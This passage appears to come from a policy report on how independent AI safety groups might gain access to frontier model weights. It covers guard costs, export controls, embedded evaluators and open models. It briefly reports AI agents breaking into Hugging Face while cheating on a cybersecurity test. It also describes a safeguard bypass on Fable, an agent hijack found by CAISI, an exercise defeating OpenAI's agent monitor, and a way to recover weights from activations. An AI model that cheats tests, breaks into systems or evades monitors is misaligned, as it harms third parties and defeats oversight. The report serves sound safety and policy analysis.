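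This rule is hard to meet for a group that only wants to study a model, because the weights of a model like OpenAI's o3 are commercial property, not a government secret. At Los Alamos, the classified parts are the network and the data that scientists give the model. A group that wanted a copy of o3 in its own office would have no classified contract for a sponsor to cite.

No general law requires a clearance to hold a company's weights, so a developer could give a copy to anyone it trusts. A clearance gives the developer evidence that someone else has investigated an organisation and its senior staff and will keep inspecting them. If an organisation has no clearance, the developer would have to vet and monitor it itself, and do so better than Meta did before its LLaMA weights leaked.

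METR had two security incidents in 2026 that such an inspection would have found. In the first, attackers stole an API key for public models. METR noticed a large increase in model usage and traced it to a researcher's personal server (METR, 2026). It then revoked the researcher's access, wiped the laptop, and tightened its rules on keeping METR credentials on outside machines. Later, attackers systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case, and it deserves some credit for publishing an account. However, METR could cancel a stolen key as soon as it found the theft, whereas it could not have disabled a stolen copy of the weights.

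### Foreign staff and the directive of June 2026

In addition, the US government grants clearances only to citizens, with rare and limited exceptions, but AI safety researchers come from many countries. For example, Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, started in London.

In June 2026 nationality briefly became a condition for using two unclassified models as well. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards to block Mythos's ability to find and exploit software flaws. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter barring foreign nationals from using either model. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try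 to sort its customers by nationality.

The government acted after a partner found a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic called the technique narrow and said it would draw similar abilities out of other public models, which faced no such ban.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the letter as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. It also warned companies about deemed exports, a legal doctrine under which giving a foreigner inside the United States access to controlled technology counts as exporting it. A company could therefore break the rule if, for example, an internal tool passed a foreign employee's question to the model.

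The ban lasted 18 days. On 26 June Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the department reserved the right to bring back the licensing requirement.

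Suppose a nonprofit had held a copy of Mythos 5 that month, and five of its twelve researchers were foreign. The letter was addressed to Anthropic and might not have bound the nonprofit directly, but Anthropic could hardly have claimed to comply while five foreigners used a copy it had supplied. The nonprofit would have had to lock them out or turn the machine off. At Los Alamos, where users of the classified network hold clearances, the same order would have changed very little.

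Most research projects can survive an 18-day interruption, but planning for another one is a bigger problem, because a group that wanted to be safe would have to hire only citizens for its main project. The group also couldn't count on an exemption. An executive order that President Trump signed ten days before the letter provides for "trusted partners" to get early access to frontier models, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the government has published no criteria for becoming one.

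### What money can buy

The physical requirements are easier. Google runs a protected Gemini model on one eight-GPU server, so a group that wanted to host a single model for its own researchers might need two, with one as a spare. It would also need a secure room and guards. For two guards to be present at all times, the group has to cover:

2 × 168 hours per week ÷ 40 hours per guard = 8.4, or about 10 guards with holidays and illness

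The prices in this table are round assumptions, since actual quotations vary a great deal with the site and the hardware.

| Item | Assumption | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two eight-GPU servers | $400,000 each | $0.8 million | None |
| Secure room | 1,000 square feet at $1,000 each | $1.0 million | None |
| Guards | 10 at $100,000 | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Security engineers | 5 at $300,000 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
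| Power, repairs and outside inspections | Lump sum | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Total | | $4.8 million | $3.0 million |

METR could afford this, since the first year would take about 7% of the $71 million. Most university teams could not afford it alone, though several might share a site.

The estimate is much higher if the developer insists on RAND's security level 4, with its security team of about 100 people. At $250,000 each, they would cost:

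100 × $250,000 = $25 million per year

That is 35% of METR's commitments every year to guard one model. RAND was considering a whole AI company, so a group with two isolated servers might need fewer people. But a thief doesn't need a larger team to steal from a small organisation, and some of the work, such as monitoring the network at night, doesn't shrink with the number of servers.

Money can therefore pay for the hardware, the room and most of the guarding. It helps less with hiring specialists. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite its funding, and security engineers who can defend against a hostile state are presumably at least as hard to find. Funding does not help a group meet citizenship requirements or find a sponsor, and the developer still has to agree.

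### Paying for a leak

A philanthropic group could not compensate a developer for lost weights. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its funding round before the June directive. A leak that reduced that valuation by 0.1% would cost investors $965 million, almost 14 times what METR raised in six months. METR also couldn't simply use the money it raised to pay damages, because donors usually give grants for particular work.

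A developer might not recover its full loss from the government either, which weakens this comparison. If OpenAI accepted that risk at Los Alamos, the laboratory's ability to pay can't have been OpenAI's main protection. Criminal trade secret law also applies to a nonprofit's employees. METR has a strong incentive to protect weights that a weapons laboratory lacks, because nearly all its work depends on developers trusting it with unreleased models. A leak of one developer's weights could end that work at every company.

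Being able to trust the group to prevent a leak matters more than its ability to pay for the damage, so the developer would still need to rely on vetting and guards.

### What a weapons laboratory gives in return

The laboratories can trade their classified nuclear expertise, which a charity has no lawful way to offer. A developer wants to know whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but most of its staff are not allowed to see the secret information they would need to judge the answers. Anthropic therefore asked NNSA to test Claude, and the work began in 2024. NNSA's experts knew which questions should cause concern and could turn some of this knowledge into warning signs that Anthropic could use outside a classified building. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier, developed with NNSA and the laboratories, to tell worrying conversations about nuclear technology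 from harmless ones. It was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests.

The same is true of Anthropic's tests of Mythos on secure government systems. The tests were part of Project Glasswing, which according to the Associated Press brought together large technology companies and others to protect critical software. Only the government could offer classified government systems for testing. OpenAI likewise wants more than feedback from the Energy Department's laboratories, and mentions their facilities, modelling tools and data in fusion energy.

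This gives the developer a reason to agree when a laboratory asks for a copy of the weights, though it doesn't explain why the laboratory should have them, since experts can question a model that the developer hosts. Government contracts also bring revenue and political standing, and Anthropic's blacklisting showed how much a developer can lose in a dispute with the government.

A safety group usually costs the developer money. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and companies have given it access and tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for a model's use. METR's opinion is valuable because it is independent, but that independence also prevents it from being a customer.

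That opinion became more valuable in the summer of 2026, as AI companies came under pressure that a critic with a good reputation can help with much more than a weapons laboratory can. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside audits. When OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November, it said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* noted that California had sued the company the same week, citing 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

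### Changing the model and criticising its maker

Scientists at Los Alamos use o3 as a tool for research on other problems, whereas safety researchers usually want to study the model itself. They may want to train away its refusals to find out what it could help a criminal do, or change its activations to see whether it behaves differently when it treats a conversation as unobserved. A licence for ordinary use might forbid both experiments.

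Even with a readable copy of the weights, researchers couldn't answer some of the most important questions. After the Hugging Face incident, METR listed what investigators would need to explain why agents misbehave. According to The Decoder, the list includes running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. METR would also like ablations, experiments that remove part of the training data to see how the resulting model changes. The weights file contains no transcripts or training data, and an ablation requires training a model again, perhaps at great expense. For these purposes, working at the developer's office is more useful than having a copy of the weights in a guarded room.

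Researchers also want to publish, and their findings may criticise the developer. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems doing AI research and found that it did not "adequately support" its conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and for how Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic has continued to work with METR and gave it much more access five months later, so criticism doesn't necessarily end a relationship.

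Developers try to limit what outsiders may write. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators could take what they learned to a rival. One proposal would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both companies objected to parts of this account. Anthropic said its established evaluators control their own conclusions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports.

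### Is security the real obstacle?

Nonprofit status isn't what keeps safety groups out. RAND and MITRE are nonprofits with clearances, and Triad, which runs Los Alamos, belongs to two public university systems and Battelle, a nonprofit research institute. The Federation of American Scientists wants centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University to assess frontier models for the government, partly because they already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

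Unlike METR, these centres have a government sponsor with classified work for them. Their sponsoring agreements also restrict outside work, which protects them from depending on the developers they would assess but leaves them less free to choose their own questions. A safety group could try to become more like them by taking a subcontract from a cleared company. It would then have to keep foreign staff away from the classified work and let the government review what it publishes about that work. Even with a clearance, the group might not get any model weights, since none of these centres is publicly known to hold a copy of a closed frontier model.

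A better objection is that a developer doesn't need the security of a weapons laboratory to protect an old model. For o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, a locked server that only a few named researchers can use might be enough, because by late 2026 a thief could probably download a comparable open model instead.

By the time a closed model is safe to lend, it may be hardly worth borrowing for general research, because researchers could download a comparable open-weight model. It would still be useful for studying that closed model in particular. A historian of o3's training, for instance, can't use a Chinese model instead. Lending the weights could reveal design choices that the developer still uses in its newer models, though it could reduce this risk by lending only models whose design it has abandoned. A flat refusal to lend any old model is difficult to defend on security grounds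 alone.

The most suspicious explanation is that developers want to protect their business and give security as the reason. OpenAI's handling of o3 is some evidence for this. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveyed developers about safety, that METR, Apollo Research and the security company Pattern Labs had received early checkpoints of o3 (versions saved during training) for testing. OpenAI presumably hosted these checkpoints itself. A month after releasing o3, it sent the model's weights to a government laboratory that had not promised to publish anything about o3's safety.

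Los Alamos was better protected than METR's offices, so this comparison doesn't separate the two motives. Limits on interviewing engineers or reading the company's internal messages are more revealing, because neither activity would let anyone steal a terabyte of weights. A developer that limits interviews is protecting design secrets, its reputation or its legal position. Some of these secrets also matter for security, because a hostile state could use them to train its own model. But a developer about to sell shares to the public also has reasons unrelated to security to avoid an unflattering report.

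Both motives are probably real. Security is a good reason to refuse a small organisation a copy of a current model, but a weaker reason to refuse it supervised access on the developer's machines, where the weights don't have to move.

### Working inside the company

In September 2026, developers promised supervised access. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer and can see much of what its employees see. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access" in reply.

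Anthropic has so far gone further. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. They probably can't read the weights file either, since it could reveal the architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

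These terms apply to an evaluator Anthropic already knew. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, does narrower reviews and needs approval to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic thinks outside evaluators of frontier models should meet: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. A facility clearance is not among them. A nonprofit can have expertise and independence, but its access and freedom to publish depend on Anthropic.

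Money is less of a barrier here than with a private copy because the developer provides the machines and guards, but the group still has to pay its staff. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture for its work as an evaluator, while nonprofits in pilot projects would use their own funds. Accenture also has a joint business with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant commercial dealings of this kind.

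OpenAI signed its four agreements on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms and welcomes the choice of assessors, but finds that they fall short of Altman's promise. The access differs with the task:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will check whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. They get selected models and checkpoints, training data and computing power for their own tests.
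- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can sample checkpoints and read records of what the model did.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies what happens inside models, will analyse model internals. Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.
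- **Transluce**, another research group, will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI runs on its models' behaviour after the main training.

Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the statement, Apollo may report that it declined. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

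In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Those two need approval to talk to anyone outside an agreed list. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to add people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed. These limits are serious for anyone investigating the company, but they matter less to a researcher who mainly wants to experiment on an unreleased model, which at least Apollo can do.

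Developers had already let a few outsiders in for shorter periods. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI first allowed them two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose summaries Greenblatt described as often incomplete, wrong or overconfident. They published their findings within about six weeks of the incident and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report noted.

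This was an emergency, but METR has also worked with several developers in calmer conditions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine models they used internally, including the models' unedited reasoning. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee finished a three-week attempt to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and they found new weaknesses. The developers kept their model weights in-house during all of this work.

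### Government institutes and laboratories

A researcher can also join a government body that developers already trust. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws and combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an outsider take over the computer session.

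OpenAI gave the British institute access that academics rarely get. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the institute received modified models with some protections removed and could read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. Its testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. The modified models let the institute test what a less restricted model would do without holding or retraining its weights, but OpenAI prepared them, so the institute depended on OpenAI to choose which protections to remove.

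The June executive order adds a classified process for testing the cyber skills of the most capable models. Participation is voluntary, and the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. A philanthropic group could contribute test questions or lend staff to an institute, but its employees would then work on the government's questions and, in the classified process, need clearances.

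Only a national laboratory offers a route to weights that are already outside the developer's control. A scientist at Los Alamos with administrator rights on Venado might be able to record o3's activations or retrain it, if the agreement with OpenAI allows this. An outside group could propose a joint project under a cooperative research agreement and ask a laboratory employee to run its experiments. The laboratory would need a reason to commit staff and time on a busy supercomputer, and it would review the results for secrets before release. No such project on o3 is publicly known. For most groups, working with the British institute or at a developer's office is more realistic.

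### Approved queries and open models

Protected hardware could in principle give researchers access to a model's internals without letting them copy the model. The researcher would write an experiment, the developer would check the code, and the machine would release only the agreed result. For example, she might train a small detector on the model's activations to recognise when the model is treating a prompt as a test. She would receive the detector's accuracy, say 87%, but none of the activations used to train it.

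The developer has to be careful about the result because raw activations can give the weights away. Take a tiny part of a model that multiplies two inputs by two secret weights and adds the products:

output = (first weight × first input) + (second weight × second input)

If inputs of 1 and 2 give an output of 13, and inputs of 2 and 1 give 11, the weights must be 3 and 5, so two recordings are enough to reveal both weights. For a layer with 10,000 inputs, about 10,000 sufficiently different recordings would in principle reveal every weight, because the same recordings can be used for all of the layer's outputs. Rounding makes this harder. A developer could still allow the research by limiting the number of recordings or returning only summaries, but someone has to examine each new experiment, which is slow. No major developer appears to offer such a service for a closed frontier model.

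A researcher working with an open-weight model needs nobody's approval to record and change activations, remove refusals or publish whatever she finds, as long as she follows the model's licence. Foreign colleagues can normally take part, and a rented server is enough for many experiments. METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement.

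Open models are a good substitute for closed ones in research on language models in general, such as testing whether a new method can detect lies. A method that works on several open models has a fair chance of working on a closed one, and the researcher can then ask an embedded evaluator to try it there. Open models are much less useful for finding out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because the answer may depend on how OpenAI trained those agents, and no public model has the same training history.

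The table shows what each route permits. "Not disclosed" means that the published terms don't settle the point.

| Route | Outputs | Activations | Further training | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes, with narrow redactions |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Yes, including some unreleased models | Yes for Goodfire; otherwise not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes, with redactions and limits on staff interviews |
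| METR and Redwood's July incident investigation | Yes, mainly records of the incident | None reported | None reported | Yes, with redactions |
| Government testing institutes | Yes, including variants with fewer protections | Not disclosed | Developer supplies modified variants | Depends on the agreement and on secrecy rules |
| Work through a national laboratory | Yes, for cleared staff | Possible on a readable copy, if the licence allows | Possible on a readable copy, if the licence allows | After a review for secrets |
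| Approved queries on protected hardware | Yes | Only through approved code | Only through approved code | Depends on the contract |
| Open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
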